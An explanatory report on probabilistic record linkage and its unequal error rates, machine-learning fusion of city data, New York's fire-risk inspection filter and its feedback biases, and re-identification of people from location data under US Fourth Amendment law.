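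The Ministry of Justice built Splink, a free software package, to link tens or hundreds of millions of records. According to *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026), Splink and the similar fastLink are the most widely used versions of the Fellegi-Sunter model. Germany's statistical office also uses Splink. *The Illusion of an Automated German Census* (2026), which simulates a census compiled from registers, notes that the Fellegi-Sunter model still generally does best in comparisons of linkage methods.

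Splink can't estimate m for a field while blocking on it, because every pair then agrees on that field, so analysts train the model several times, blocking on different fields each time. They can also give near-agreement its own probabilities, so that "Jonson" and "Johnson" count for less than an exact match but more than a disagreement. *Running Splink in Production* (Ministry of Justice, 2026) explains that the ministry reruns its linkage every week but typically retrains the model only once a year. If the results shift between trainings, the likely cause is a change in the data.

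Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the fields are independent among matches and also among non-matches. Address fields often aren't. Two neighbouring buildings share a street, a postcode and a district, so a model that scores all three counts nearly the same evidence three times. Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage would withstand such failures if the files held enough identifying information. That may be true of the ranking of pairs, but it is less true of the stated probabilities. Alexandersson (2024), in *Comparing the linkage performance of fastLink, Match\*Pro and Splink*, accepted only links to which Splink gave a probability of at least 0.999999999. If those probabilities were accurate, the expected number of false matches in the whole run would be far below one. On simulated records with 660,227 true matches, Splink found about 627,000 and made four false ones. When he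 removed social security numbers, it found about 579,000 true matches.

### How one wrong link joins two histories

Agencies usually want to gather all of a person's records, not just two. Software treats each record as a point in a graph and draws a line between any two that score above the threshold. It then gives each connected group of records a single identity, even if some of them are linked only through other records.

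Matching records in pairs can merge different people. Suppose a household has three records: Maria Lopez, born in 1990; Marco Lopez, born in 1962; and "M. Lopez", with no birth date. The incomplete record resembles both of the others, so a system may link it to each. It would then treat all three as one person, although Maria's and Marco's records plainly conflict. Draisbach, Christen and Naumann (2019) point out that groups formed this way can contain records too dissimilar to count as duplicates, and they compare algorithms that regroup the records afterwards.

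The risk of merging two people by mistake grows with the number of records each has. If one person has five records and another has four, there are 20 pairs between them, and a single false link merges all nine records. If each pair has a one in 1,000 chance of a false link, and errors are independent, the chance of a merger is about 2 percent. For people with 30 and 40 records, there are 1,200 pairs and the chance is about 70 percent. Errors in one person's records tend to repeat, so the real figure would be lower. Still, people who often deal with agencies have more records that could be falsely linked to someone else's.

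The Ministry of Justice's *Graph metrics* advises looking for bridges, which are single links whose removal would split a group in two, and for large groups with few links among their members. Neither proves that records were linked wrongly. Someone who changed her surname and address on marriage might also have two sets of records joined by a single link, and removing it would make her appear to be two people.

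### Measured errors, and who bears them

*Evaluation of the Accuracy of Probabilistic Record Linkage Across Sociodemographic Categories* (Barboi, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) checked a Fellegi-Sunter algorithm against 62,000 pairs of Indiana records reviewed by hand. The algorithm found between 70 and 97 percent of true matches, depending on the database and the age group. *Sociodemographic differences in linkage error* (Randall, Brown and colleagues, 2018) reported better results for four Australian sets of hospital and emergency records. Its linkage found 97.1 to 98.8 percent of true matches, and 98.6 to 99.4 percent of the links were correct, but it had the advantage of weights that were calculated from known matches.

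Matching errors are considerably more common for some groups than others. In the intensive-care data from England, Scotland and Wales, the odds of at least one missed match were 3.6 times as high for Black patients as for white patients, after adjustment for age, deprivation and other factors. The odds of a false match were 4.1 times as high. For Asian patients, the figures were 1.4 and 3.2. The false-match figures are imprecise because they are based on only 82 patients; the plausible range for Black patients is 1.8 to 9.4. If a group has more of both errors, moving the match threshold won't help, because it reduces one error by increasing the other.

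In *Cluster-based name embeddings reduce ethnic disparities in record linkage quality*, Lam, Cortina-Borja and colleagues (2026) investigated why such gaps arise. They added realistic errors to names in North Carolina's voter register and used Splink to link the damaged records to the originals. The gaps were modest when every group had the same rate of name errors. They became large when the researchers put errors in about 1 percent of white voters' names but in over a third of first names and two thirds of surnames for Indigenous and Pacific Islander voters. The table gives the results for these unequal error rates.

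| Percentage of matches missed | Similarity of spelling | Spelling, with more weight for rare names | Name structure also compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2.6 | 15.3 | 18.1 |
| Black | 15.8 | 23.9 | 18.7 |
| Asian | 56.0 | 46.1 | 21.9 |
| Hispanic | 63.1 | 51.5 | 28.3 |
| Indigenous or Pacific Islander | 77.8 | 75.3 | 34.4 |
| *False matches, all voters* | *1.80* | *0.55* | *4.28* |

The researchers chose the unequal error rates as a stress test, so the size of the gaps is a poor guide to any real register. The differences between methods are more informative. Giving more weight to rare names narrowed the gap between white and Hispanic voters from 60 to 36 percentage points, but about half of that narrowing came from missing more white voters. Comparing features of first names, such as length and number of parts, helped most of the minority groups a great deal but produced nearly eight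 times as many false matches.

People who move often are harder to link because their addresses disagree. In the example above, the streets disagree in 30 percent of true matches. For frequent movers the figure might be 70 percent. The ratio for a different street should then be 0.70 instead of 0.30, and the probability after blocking should be 91 percent instead of 82. A model that uses the same m for everyone therefore rejects too many of these people's true matches. *Utilising identifier error variation in linkage of large administrative data sources* found in simulations that adjusting the weights to individual characteristics reduced the resulting bias.

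The evidence on people who move house is mostly indirect. Randall and colleagues found worse linkage for younger people in all four datasets and suggested frequent moves as one reason. Deprivation had no consistent effect, because linkage was worse for poorer patients in Western Australia's hospital data but for richer ones in New South Wales's. But *Linking education and hospital data in England* found that pupils from the most deprived areas, and those from ethnic minorities, were least likely to link to a hospital record.

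These studies compare ethnic groups rather than comparing migrants with people born locally, but some of the mechanisms would affect migrants in particular. Clerks may transliterate the same name differently, which lowers m. Agencies that don't know someone's birth date often enter 1 January, which raises u for that date. Randall and colleagues also mention that a very large proportion of Vietnamese women share the middle name Thi, so agreement on it is weak evidence that two records concern the same woman.

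Such studies may leave out the people with the worst records. Barboi and colleagues counted a pair towards a racial group only if both records listed the same race, and 62 percent of records in their largest database listed no race. Kane (2024), in *Bias in Data Linking*, notes that reviewers checking pairs by hand often disagree about the difficult ones, and that even a large labelled sample contains few errors to study, with fewer still for any one group.

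### When a decision depends on the link

A false match adds part of someone else's history to a person's record, and a missed match leaves out part of their own. The harm depends on how the agency uses the records. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record*, the ministry has used Splink to find defendants' probation records when their cases are being prepared for sentence. In a pilot in Essex, Splink identified the police reference numbers of people on probation, and the police checked those numbers daily for new arrests. With a false match, a probation officer could learn of a stranger's arrest and treat it as a breach by the person under supervision. A missed match would hide a real arrest from the officer, which might benefit the person under supervision but put a future victim at risk.

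In other settings, a missed match hurts the person directly. A doctor may not see an earlier diagnosis, or a benefits office may not find the record that proves someone qualifies. Missed matches can also mislead the people who plan services. Randall and colleagues describe a study in which poor linkage made men with HIV appear to go into hospital less than half as often as other men. With better linkage, the study found that they went in about one and a half times as often.

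The right threshold therefore depends on the use. Let p be the probability that a link is correct, F the cost of a false match and M the cost of a missed one. Linking has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and not linking has an expected cost of pM, so linking is better when

p > F / (F + M)

If a false match and a missed match are equally harmful, the threshold for linking two records is a 50 percent probability that they match. If a false match is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 90 percent. The pair with a probability of 82 percent could then go into a statistical table, but a clerk should examine it before anyone uses it in a sentencing report. The ministry publishes its linked identities at three thresholds for analysts and advises that operational uses usually need stricter thresholds and more manual review. Stricter thresholds also cause more missed matches, especially among groups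 whose names and addresses agencies record badly.

Matching is automatic in most of the ministry's uses of Splink. The ministry has no complaints procedure specific to Splink because, it says, the tool does not directly make decisions about individuals, but people can complain through the ordinary channels of the justice system. When staff find a wrong link, they can record an override that prevents it from recurring.

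## Models trained on many city datasets at once

Once a city has linked its records, it can use them to make predictions, such as how heavy traffic will be or which buildings are dangerous. To use a Kalman filter, an engineer must specify how each source relates to the quantity being estimated, and nobody knows how to do that for satellite images, complaints and tax records. A machine-learning model estimates the relationship from past cases. It contains many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training software changes gradually to bring the model's predictions closer to what happened.

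### Turning maps, images and records into numbers

These models take in only lists of numbers, so engineers convert each kind of data first. A map becomes a grid, with numbers for each square such as the count of shops and the length of road. A time series is already a list, which they cut into stretches such as the last 24 hours. A tax record becomes a row of amounts, with a 1 or 0 for each yes-or-no fact. Images and text usually need their own neural network, which condenses a photograph or a complaint into a few hundred numbers, called an embedding. Training gives similar things similar embeddings, but a person usually can't tell what a single number in an embedding means.

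The lists also have to describe the same place and time. A weather station may serve a whole city, while a tax record covers one plot. An engineer forecasting something for every square kilometre might copy the weather reading to each square and add up the tax records inside it.

### Four families of methods

*Deep Learning for Cross-Domain Data Fusion in Urban Computing* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2024) sorts the methods into four families by what the model computes.

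Feature-based fusion merges the lists directly. If a square's traffic list is [2, 5] and its weather list is [1, −3], adding them gives [3, 2], multiplying them gives [2, −15], and joining them end to end gives [2, 5, 1, −3]. Joining keeps the sources separate until later in the model, whereas a sum such as [3, 2] could have come from many different pairs of lists. Some feature-based models use a graph, in which each square is a point and lines connect squares that are close together or that many people travel between. The model updates each square's list using the lists of the squares connected to it. Feature-based methods are fast enough for live traffic, but Zou and colleagues consider them too coarse for tasks that depend on matching details across very different sources.

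In alignment-based fusion, the model works out which parts of one source matter to which parts of another. The usual technique is cross-attention. If X holds the lists for one source and Y those for another, the model computes

Q = XW₁, K = YW₂, V = YW₃
A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)
Z = AV

The three W matrices contain weights learned in training, and d is the length of each list in K. QKᵀ scores every item in X against every item in Y, and softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to one. For example, a road sensor might score 2 against a notice of roadworks, 1 against a notice of a concert and 0 against a library's opening hours. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives shares of 67, 24 and 9 percent. The model then blends the three notices' lists in those proportions. Because the model compares every item with every other, the amount of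 computation grows with the square of the number of items.

Contrast-based fusion trains the model to recognise which items belong together. It might see a satellite image of a district with the correct description and several descriptions of other places. The quantity that training reduces is

L = −log[ exp(s) / (exp(s) + Σ exp(sₖ)) ]

where s is the similarity between the image and its own description, and each sₖ is its similarity to a wrong one. If s is 2 and two wrong descriptions score 1 and 0, L is 0.41. If training raises s to 4, L falls to 0.07.

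In UrbanCLIP (2023), a language model writes a description of each satellite image, and contrastive training brings the embeddings of the image and its description closer together. Another model can then use the image embeddings to estimate, for example, an area's population. The description adds what the language model learned in training about similar-looking places, but no new observation of the district. If the language model misidentifies a warehouse as a block of flats, the description contains the same error but looks like independent evidence. UrbanVLP, a later system, adds street-level photographs, which are new evidence, and methods for checking the quality of the generated text.

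Generation-based fusion trains a model to produce one kind of data from others. One technique hides some of the readings during training and has the model fill them in from the rest. The trained model can then estimate a broken detector's speeds from data on nearby roads and the weather. Another technique trains the model to predict each item in a sequence from those before it. These models are expensive to train and usually too slow for live control. Their output can also be mistaken for measurements, so a city that stores estimated speeds alongside measured ones needs to label the estimates.

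The families of methods overlap. GeoMAN, which forecasts air-quality and water-quality sensor readings, relies on attention, but Zou and colleagues list it as feature-based and discuss it again under generation.

### A traffic model from input to output

Microsoft's ST-ResNet forecasts how much traffic will enter and leave each grid square of a city in the next interval. Its main input is three groups of past traffic maps, from the last few intervals, the same time on recent days and the same time in recent weeks. A separate network processes each group. Each layer updates every square's value using its neighbours' values, so after several layers a jam can affect the forecast for squares some distance away.

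The three networks each produce a map, and the model combines them with different weights for each square:

forecast = W₁∘X₁ + W₂∘X₂ + W₃∘X₃ + E

X₁, X₂ and X₃ are the maps based on recent intervals, days and weeks. The symbol ∘ means that the model multiplies each map by its weights square by square. E is an adjustment that a smaller network computes from the weather and the calendar.

Suppose that for one square the three maps give 120, 100 and 90 vehicles, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The weighted sum is 111. If rain lowers it by 15, the forecast is 96. The real model works with rescaled numbers, but the steps are the same. If 104 vehicles then arrive, the error is 8, and training adjusts all the weights together to reduce the average squared error over many such cases. After training, the forecast may depend mainly on the daily pattern for a square full of offices, and on the last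 half hour for one beside a stadium.

### When another source helps

In an ablation, researchers remove one data source, retrain the model and compare the results to find out what that source contributes. In the Rotterdam queue study, leaving out the vehicle counts barely changed the error. A source may add little because the other sources already contain much of the same information.

The effect of overlap is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose two sources each have a correlation of r with the outcome and ρ with each other. The share of the outcome's variation that the best weighted sum of the two explains is

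R² = 2r² / (1 + ρ)

Suppose two data sources each have a correlation of r = 0.6 with the outcome, so either one alone explains 36 percent of the variance. If the sources are uncorrelated with each other (ρ = 0), together they explain 72 percent. If ρ is 0.9, they explain only 38 percent. An ablation that removes one source at a time would then make each look nearly worthless, because removing either loses only 2 percentage points, although removing both would lose all 38.

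*Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) tests a case in which the data sources have different weaknesses. It uses 9.6 million complaints to New York's 311 line from 2021 to 2023, covering 139 types of problem, and about a million inspection ratings covering five types, including street condition and rats. Complaints are plentiful but depend on who chooses to report a problem. The inspection ratings are more reliable, but there are far fewer of them because the city rates each street only about once a year.

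Many inspections happen because someone complained. The researchers removed these inspections because they would bring the bias of the complaints into the ratings. The rat data did not give the reason for each visit, so the researchers kept only visits made in the same week as many others in the same census tract, as happens in the city's scheduled block-by-block inspections. Their model predicts the rating for each tract and type of problem. It then predicts whether anyone will complain, given that rating and the residents' characteristics.

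Predictions from the model that used both ratings and complaints correlated 5.3 times as strongly with real ratings as predictions from a model that used complaints alone. On partly simulated data, the correlation was 1.8 times as strong. These ratios don't show how strong the correlations were, and a rise from 0.1 to 0.53 would matter much more to a city than one from 0.02 to 0.106, though both are 5.3-fold. Adding complaints to ratings helped most when ratings were scarce and complaints were a good guide to them. But Balachandar and colleagues cite a study in Washington, D.C., in which complaints about rats did not accurately predict what inspectors found.

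### Ranking New York's illegal conversions

New York began ranking complaints about illegal conversions after two apartment fires killed five people in the spring of 2011. Michael Flowers described the method in a 2012 interview with the technology publisher O'Reilly. His analysts made a file of all 900,000 structures in the city and added data from about 19 agencies, such as whether the owner was behind on property tax or the building was in foreclosure. They compared the file with five years of fires to see which characteristics were associated with fires, then asked inspectors whether the results matched what they saw on site. The city checked each new complaint against the file and sent the 5 percent with the highest fire risk to inspectors as urgent.

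By 2013 the analysts had based the filter on past illegal-conversion violations instead of fires. According to the NYC Mayor's Office of Data Analytics, the filter applied a few rules about a building's age, complaints, violations, liens and unpaid taxes. The analysts needed only Excel for the first analysis, though on their old computers the program broke down after 36,000 rows.

The best-known result is an increase in the share of inspections that led to an order to vacate all or part of the building. Flowers reported an increase from 13 to 70 percent in the White House's *Efficiency through Strategic Data Analysis* (2012). Other official figures differ. According to the Habitat Group's *Bloomberg Unveils New Approach to Target Illegal Conversions* (2011), the mayor announced a pilot with a lower rate and a lower baseline.

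| Source | Ordinary rate | With the ranking | What the ranking's figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Habitat Group, 2011 pilot | 3% | About 40% | Selected buildings that needed vacating |
| O'Reilly, 2012 | 13% | 70–80% | Inspections of urgent complaints that found such conditions |
| White House, 2012 | 13% | 70% | "Rate for vacating illegal conversions" |
| NYC Mayor’s Office of Data Analytics, 2013 | Under 8% | 70% | Dangerous cases found by targeting 30% of complaints |

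The 70 percent in the 2013 report measures something different from the 70 percent in 2012. Of roughly 18,000 complaints a year, about 1,400 concerned buildings dangerous enough to vacate. Targeting 30 percent of complaints would mean 5,400 visits, which would find 70 percent of the dangerous cases, or 980. Only about 18 percent of those visits would therefore find a dangerous building, though that is still 2.3 times the rate across all complaints.

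Both figures could be right. If 70 percent of the 900 most urgent complaints were dangerous, that would be 630 of the 980 cases, and the next 4,500 complaints would contain the other 350. The ranking would then be excellent for the first 900 complaints and much weaker after that.

The ranking may not explain the whole rise, because the city changed the inspections at the same time. Joint teams of fire and buildings staff began visiting within 48 hours of an urgent complaint, partly to improve the chance of being let in. Inspectors had been getting in about half the time. At that rate, no ranking could have led to vacate orders on 70 percent of all visits. Either the joint teams got in far more often, or the 70 percent figure leaves out visits where nobody opened the door.

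Vacate orders also depend on policy. Honan (2016), in *Number of Illegally Converted Apartments Busted by City Plummets Since 2012*, reported that the orders fell from 1,032 in 2012 to 630 in 2015, though the 2015 count was not final. The Department of Buildings said that experienced inspectors had retired or changed jobs, and that it now preferred to have owners fix the problem without evicting anyone. That preference is reasonable, since closing a firetrap left several families homeless, as City Journal noted. But a model trained on vacate orders would treat the change of policy as a fall in danger.

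### The buildings that nobody found

A hit rate is the share of inspected buildings that turn out to be dangerous, so it gives no information about the buildings that inspectors did not enter. If 1,000 visits lead to 700 vacate orders, the hit rate is 70 percent whether the city has 1,400 dangerous buildings or 14,000. Inspectors would have found half of the dangerous buildings in the first case and 5 percent in the second.

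The same applies to a model that combined home values, fires, crime, tax, census and water-shutoff data with past inspections to choose which properties to inspect. Data-Smart City Solutions, a Harvard programme, reported that 78 percent of the properties the model chose had a violation, compared with 53 percent of visits prompted by complaints. Even figures for the share of problems found usually count only known problems. For example, Copeland's *Big Data in the Big Apple* (2016) gives the fire ranking's figure of about 70 percent as a share of the severe violations that inspectors discovered.

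New York's filter can miss a dangerous building because nobody complains about it, or even after someone does. According to the New York City Department of Buildings, inspectors gained access in response to only 26.9 percent of illegal-conversion complaints in fiscal 2025, against a target of 44 percent. The department may close a complaint after two failed visits, so a building can drop out of the queue before an inspector has seen inside.

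### Records of contact with agencies

An agency's files record the people and places it has dealt with, so someone it has never visited has a clean record, whatever they have done. The New York City Comptroller found that the Department of Buildings does not routinely inspect existing one- and two-family homes. The neighbourhoods with the most penalties were those with the most complaints, but the Comptroller could not tell whether they also had the most violations. Most complaints are anonymous. Housing advocates suspect that some come from developers who hope to force owners to sell, but neither the auditors nor the department could confirm this or rule it out. The department replied that it also acts on reports from other agencies, professionals and its own inspectors, and that it enforces the code without bias.

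Willingness to complain also varies. Among neighbourhoods with the same inspection ratings, Balachandar and colleagues found more complaints where residents were richer, older, better educated or more often white. Flowers said in Computerwoche's *How Big Data Save Lives in New York City* that the city was sending its resources "where the complaints are instead of where the conditions are". His example was lower Manhattan, which he described as full of complaints although inspectors found more illegal conversions in other boroughs. The department's count, which Honan gives, does not support this example, because Queens had 8,889 complaints in 2012 and Manhattan had 1,023.

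Combining records can make this bias harder to see. One call to 311 can lead to a violation at the Department of Buildings, a default judgment at the hearings office if the owner misses the hearing, and a lien at the Department of Finance if the penalty goes unpaid. A model that draws on all four agencies then has four signs of trouble that began with one caller. The later records do add information, because an inspector found a violation and the owner failed to pay, but an identical house next door that nobody reported would have none of these records.

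The choice of record also matters, because a score based on violations would send inspectors to different places from one based on unpaid penalties. The Comptroller's auditors found that the districts with the most violations had mainly white and Asian households, while Black households were the most prominent group in the districts with the most heavily penalised homes.

Researchers can correct for uneven reporting by modelling complaints separately from conditions, as Balachandar and colleagues do. This correction requires some ratings that complaints did not influence, and only five of the 139 types of problem in their data have such ratings.

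### Feedback from past enforcement

If past enforcement raises a score, and a higher score brings more enforcement, an early error can persist. Suppose two districts have the same number of dangerous homes, but the city has recorded 60 violations in one and 40 in the other because residents of the first complain more. The city has 50 inspections to assign, and a fifth of inspections in either district find a violation.

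If the city divides the visits in proportion to past violations, it makes 30 in one district, where it finds six more violations, and 20 in the other, where it finds four more. The totals become 66 and 44, the same ratio as before, so the new data seem to confirm the old. If it sends every inspector to the higher-ranked district, the totals become 70 and 40, and the gap widens even though conditions in the two districts are identical.

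New York's filter could produce such feedback, because unpaid penalties can become liens and liens raise a building's priority. No one has measured whether this changed many scores. The effect is probably weaker than in the example, since the filter only reorders complaints that inspectors are supposed to visit anyway. Training on fires, as the analysts did at first, also helps, because the city learns of a serious fire whether or not an inspector has been to the building. But it doesn't remove the bias from the other inputs, and there are few serious fires to learn from.

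The most direct remedy is to inspect some places at random. Suppose inspectors entered the buildings in a random 400 of the 12,600 complaints that New York's filter leaves unflagged each year, and found eight that were dangerous. That rate of 2 percent would suggest that the filter misses about 250 dangerous buildings a year, with a plausible range of roughly 130 to 490. The city could also use the 400 cases for retraining, since the filter did not select them.

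Each random visit takes the place of a visit to a building near the top of the list, and many residents would object to an official asking to search their home for no particular reason. Access is an even bigger obstacle. At the 2025 rate, inspectors would need nearly 1,500 complaints to get inside 400 times, and the people who let them in may have less to hide than those who don't. A sample of complaints also leaves out buildings that nobody has reported. Random or scheduled inspection works much better for streets, which anyone can examine without permission.

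A city can also keep the ranking but give every risk group some of the visits. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares this kind of weighted allocation with strict ranking, in which the agency serves the top group before moving on to the next. If a city has 100 high-risk, 300 medium-risk and 600 low-risk buildings and can make 100 inspections, strict ranking covers all the high-risk buildings and none of the others. Splitting the inspections 70, 20 and 10 gives buildings in the three groups chances of 70, 6.7 and 1.7 percent. Thirty high-risk buildings are missed, but the city learns something about the medium-risk and low-risk ones. The paper also shows that under strict ranking the ratio between two populations' chances of being served can grow without limit as resources shrink. It treats the resource as a benefit, such as housing. An inspection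 can benefit a tenant and burden the owner, so it is less obvious which population loses out.

### Which source raised a score

In Beyond Transparency, Flowers names unpaid property tax and foreclosure filings as two of the filter's most important inputs. That may not help an owner who wants to know why their building has a high score, because it describes the filter as a whole and their building may have been flagged for something else.

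Removing one source and measuring how far the score falls understates that source's importance when sources overlap. Suppose a building scores 10 with neither tax arrears nor a foreclosure, 40 with either one and 45 with both. Removing either lowers the score by only 5, although together they added 35.

Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of a game among its players, avoid this. They add the sources one at a time, in every possible order, and give each source its average effect:

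φᵢ = average over all orders of [f(earlier sources and i) − f(earlier sources)]

where f is the score. Tax arrears add 30 when they come first and 5 when they come second, an average of 17.5. The foreclosure also gets 17.5, and the two add up to the full 35.

With data from 19 agencies there are 2¹⁹, or 524,288, combinations of sources, so software usually estimates the average from a sample of them. The software also needs a rule for scoring a building when a source is left out. It might fill in the city average or the value typical of similar buildings, and these two rules can give quite different explanations of the same score. Filling in averages can also create impossible buildings, such as one with a foreclosure and no mortgage.

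Shapley values explain how the model reached its score, but not how the data came about. If a lien began as a penalty after a neighbour's complaint, the method credits the lien to the Department of Finance. The owner would learn that unpaid debt raised the score, but not that the debt started with a 311 call. If the model works with embeddings, the explanation may be even vaguer, for instance that a satellite image added 12 points. New York's filter of a few rules is much easier to explain, because an official can see which rules a building met.

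## What combined data reveal that separate data do not

A plate reader is a camera that converts vehicle number plates to text and stores them with the time and place. Suppose one photographs a car outside a hospital on a Tuesday morning. The driver could be a patient, a visitor, a nurse or someone delivering bread. If the same car is there every Tuesday and Thursday for two months, and the city's housing register shows that its owner has just asked for a ground-floor flat, the city can infer that the owner is probably ill, even though it holds no medical record.

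The case for treating such combining as a harm in its own right is the aggregation argument, which American lawyers also call the mosaic theory. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Each record alone reveals little.
2. Combined, the records support conclusions that none of them supports alone.
3. The size of an intrusion depends on what someone learns, and not only on what they collect.
4. Combining records therefore needs its own justification, even if there was a good reason to collect each one.

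The first premise has exceptions. For example, one photograph of a car outside an abortion clinic may reveal a lot. Such exceptions barely weaken the argument, because a record that is revealing by itself needs a justification anyway. The second premise is a factual claim that researchers have tested. Most of the dispute is about the third premise.

### How few points single out a traveller

In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied fifteen months of phone records from 1.5 million people in a small European country. The records had no names, only the hour of each call or text and the antenna that carried it. The researchers picked a few of one person's records at random and checked whether anyone else had used the same antennas in the same hours. Two records were enough to single out more than half of the people, and four were enough to single out 95 percent.

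Each point, meaning a place and an hour, rules out most of the remaining candidates. Suppose one in 100 of a city's million residents is near a given antenna in a given hour. One point leaves 10,000 candidates, two leave 100, three leave one, and after four the expected number of strangers who still fit is 0.01. Real movements overlap more than this, because neighbours with the same commute share many points.

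Blurring the data gave only partial protection. When the researchers recorded time in 15-hour blocks, four points still singled out more than 60 percent of people. When they blurred location as well, using seven-hour blocks and clusters of seven antennas, the share fell below 40 percent.

The result varies between places. In Shenzhen, *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75 percent of phone users, and that further points raised this only to about 80 percent. Being in a larger dataset seems to offer little extra protection. De Montjoye and two colleagues estimated in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* that four points would single out 93 percent of people in a dataset of 60 million. That estimate comes from a statistical model of how often, when and where people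 use their phones, and the minimum the researchers could prove was 22 percent.

Naming a trace's owner is harder than singling out the trace. The test points came from the file itself, whereas a real observer has to learn a person's whereabouts from another source, which may not line up with the file. In *Towards matching user mobility traces in large-scale datasets*, Kondor, Hashemian and colleagues (2017) tried this harder task with a week of phone records and a week of transit-card taps from Singapore, both from the spring of 2011. Their method looks for occasions when a phone and a card were active at about the same time and within a plausible distance, up to 2 km for someone on a bus or train. It rules out a pair if the phone was across the island when the card's owner tapped in.

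For people who made three or four trips a day, the researchers expected to match 16.8 percent correctly after one week and over 55 percent after four weeks. Each extra week adds coincidences that a stranger's phone is unlikely to share. They had only one week of data and no list of true matches, so they calculated both rates from a model, and the four-week rate is an extrapolation. If that rate is roughly right, deleting traces after a week protects people far better than deleting them after a month.

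In Melbourne, researchers identified real travellers from the records of Myki, the card that passengers use to pay for public transport in the state of Victoria. The organisers of a 2018 data-science competition had given the records to participants. According to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), the file held 1.8 billion touch-on and touch-off events from 15.1 million cards over three years. The transport agency had given each card a new number, but used the same new number for all of that card's trips.

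Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague (2019), in *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off*, found their own travel cards in the data file because they knew when and where they had travelled. They then used a single shared journey to get from one of their own cards to a companion's. They also identified strangers, as well as a member of the state parliament who often tweeted about taking the train and who gave permission for the search. This was easier because the file listed about 70 card types, including ones for parliamentarians, police and asylum seekers. An acquaintance who saw a parliamentarian board at a quiet station would find very few cards that matched.

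Most of the harm came from giving each card the same number on every trip. Someone who recognised one of a person's trips could then see up to three years of that person's travel. If the agency had given every trip a new random number, they would have learned about that trip only.

New York made a different mistake with its taxi records. It replaced each taxi's number with a code computed from that number, but there are so few valid taxi numbers that an engineer could compute the code for every one. *Revealing urban area from mobile positioning data* notes that people then combined the trips with press photographs of celebrities in cabs, which often showed the taxi's number, and could learn where the celebrities went.

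These studies show that the second premise is true of location data, but they do not measure how often anyone with bad intentions makes the effort.

### Whether learning more is a greater intrusion

Critics of the argument can accept all of this and still deny that the police or the city intrude further when they learn more from records they already hold lawfully.

Detectives could always follow a suspect by hand, but rarely for long. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated that a covert team of five cars costs about $275 an hour, and a satellite tracker used for 28 days about 36 cents an hour. Over those 28 days, the team would cost about $185,000 and the tracker about $240. Low cost is not wrong in itself, and it is welcome when police are searching for a kidnapper. But high cost used to confine long surveillance to people whom the police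 had some reason to suspect, and a cheap database removes that limit unless a rule replaces it. Police can also use a database to trace where a car went last month, before anyone suspected the driver, which a surveillance team cannot do.

Drivers let others see their car each time they use a public road, but in practice nobody sees the whole series of sightings. Many strangers see a car in a month, but hardly any of them sees it twice and knows that it is the same one. Judge Sara Hill, who ruled on a plate-reader search in Oklahoma in October 2026, used a comparison to answer another objection, that people on a public road have already shown themselves to everyone. Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026) quotes the comparison at length. In it, we expect a friend to mention having seen us drive past a shop last week, but we don't expect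 anyone to hand us a log of where our car has been for 30 days, with photographs, and add that police across the country will get a copy.

The hardest objection to answer is that nobody can say how many records are too many. Law professor Orin Kerr developed it in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2012). If one sighting is not a search but a thousand are, a judge has to decide how many sightings make a search. The judge also has to decide which kinds of surveillance to add together, whether the police then need a warrant, and how much of the evidence to exclude if they had none. Kerr preferred the traditional approach, in which courts examine each step of an investigation by itself.

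People can live with arbitrary legal limits, such as speed limits, if they know where they are, but an officer doesn't know where the limit on searching is. With combined city data, it is especially hard to decide what to count together. If an officer looks up ten plate sightings, two transit trips and an hour of street video, it is unclear whether that is one large search or three small ones. An officer could also avoid any limit on a single query by splitting it.

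### What US courts have decided

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. Police conduct a search when they intrude on a reasonable expectation of privacy, and they usually need a warrant to do so. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that drivers generally have no such expectation about their movements on public roads. It left open whether "dragnet type" surveillance might be different, and later courts have had to decide when a database amounts to that kind of surveillance.

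| Ruling | What the police obtained or could consult | A search? |
|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter v. United States* (Supreme Court, 2018) | 127 days of phone-tower records, about 101 locations a day | Yes |
| *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore* (appeals court, 2021) | Aerial images of about 90% of the city in daylight, kept for 45 days | Yes |
| *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (trial court, 2026) | A city's network of plate readers | No |
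| *Chatrie v. United States* (Supreme Court, June 2026) | Up to two hours of phone locations, recorded about every two minutes | Yes |
| *United States v. Riley* (trial court, September 2026) | Four photographs of a suspect's car from each of two cities | No |
| *United States v. Kyle* (trial court, October 2026) | More than 50 plate sightings over about a month, in several states | Yes |
| Alabama ruling (trial court, November 2026) | Results of a plate-reader query about a suspect | No |

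In Carpenter, the Court largely accepted the third premise. It reasoned that people carry their phones everywhere, so phone location records show visits to doctors and political offices as well as journeys on public streets. It also reasoned that police can use the records to trace a person's movements from before they suspected anyone. The Court called its ruling narrow and did not extend it to ordinary security cameras.

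The Baltimore case comes closest to the aggregation argument, because no single source identified anyone. Each person was a dot in the aerial images. The city argued that the dots were anonymous, but the appeals court said analysts could follow one to the house where the person spent the night, or compare its path with data from street cameras and plate readers. The court therefore judged the images on what the police could learn by combining them with their other data. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court took a related view in 2023, holding that automated analysis of data the police already have is a separate intrusion.

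In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police looking for a bank robber had asked Google which phones were near the bank. The government argued that the location data covered too short a period to count as a search. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument, according to the official summary of the decision, because even brief monitoring can reveal a great deal and because the police could pick the period they wanted from an all-encompassing database. For phone location, the ruling avoids Kerr's problem of counting how much data makes a search, since any amount is a search. It also departs from the mosaic theory, under which a handful of records is harmless.

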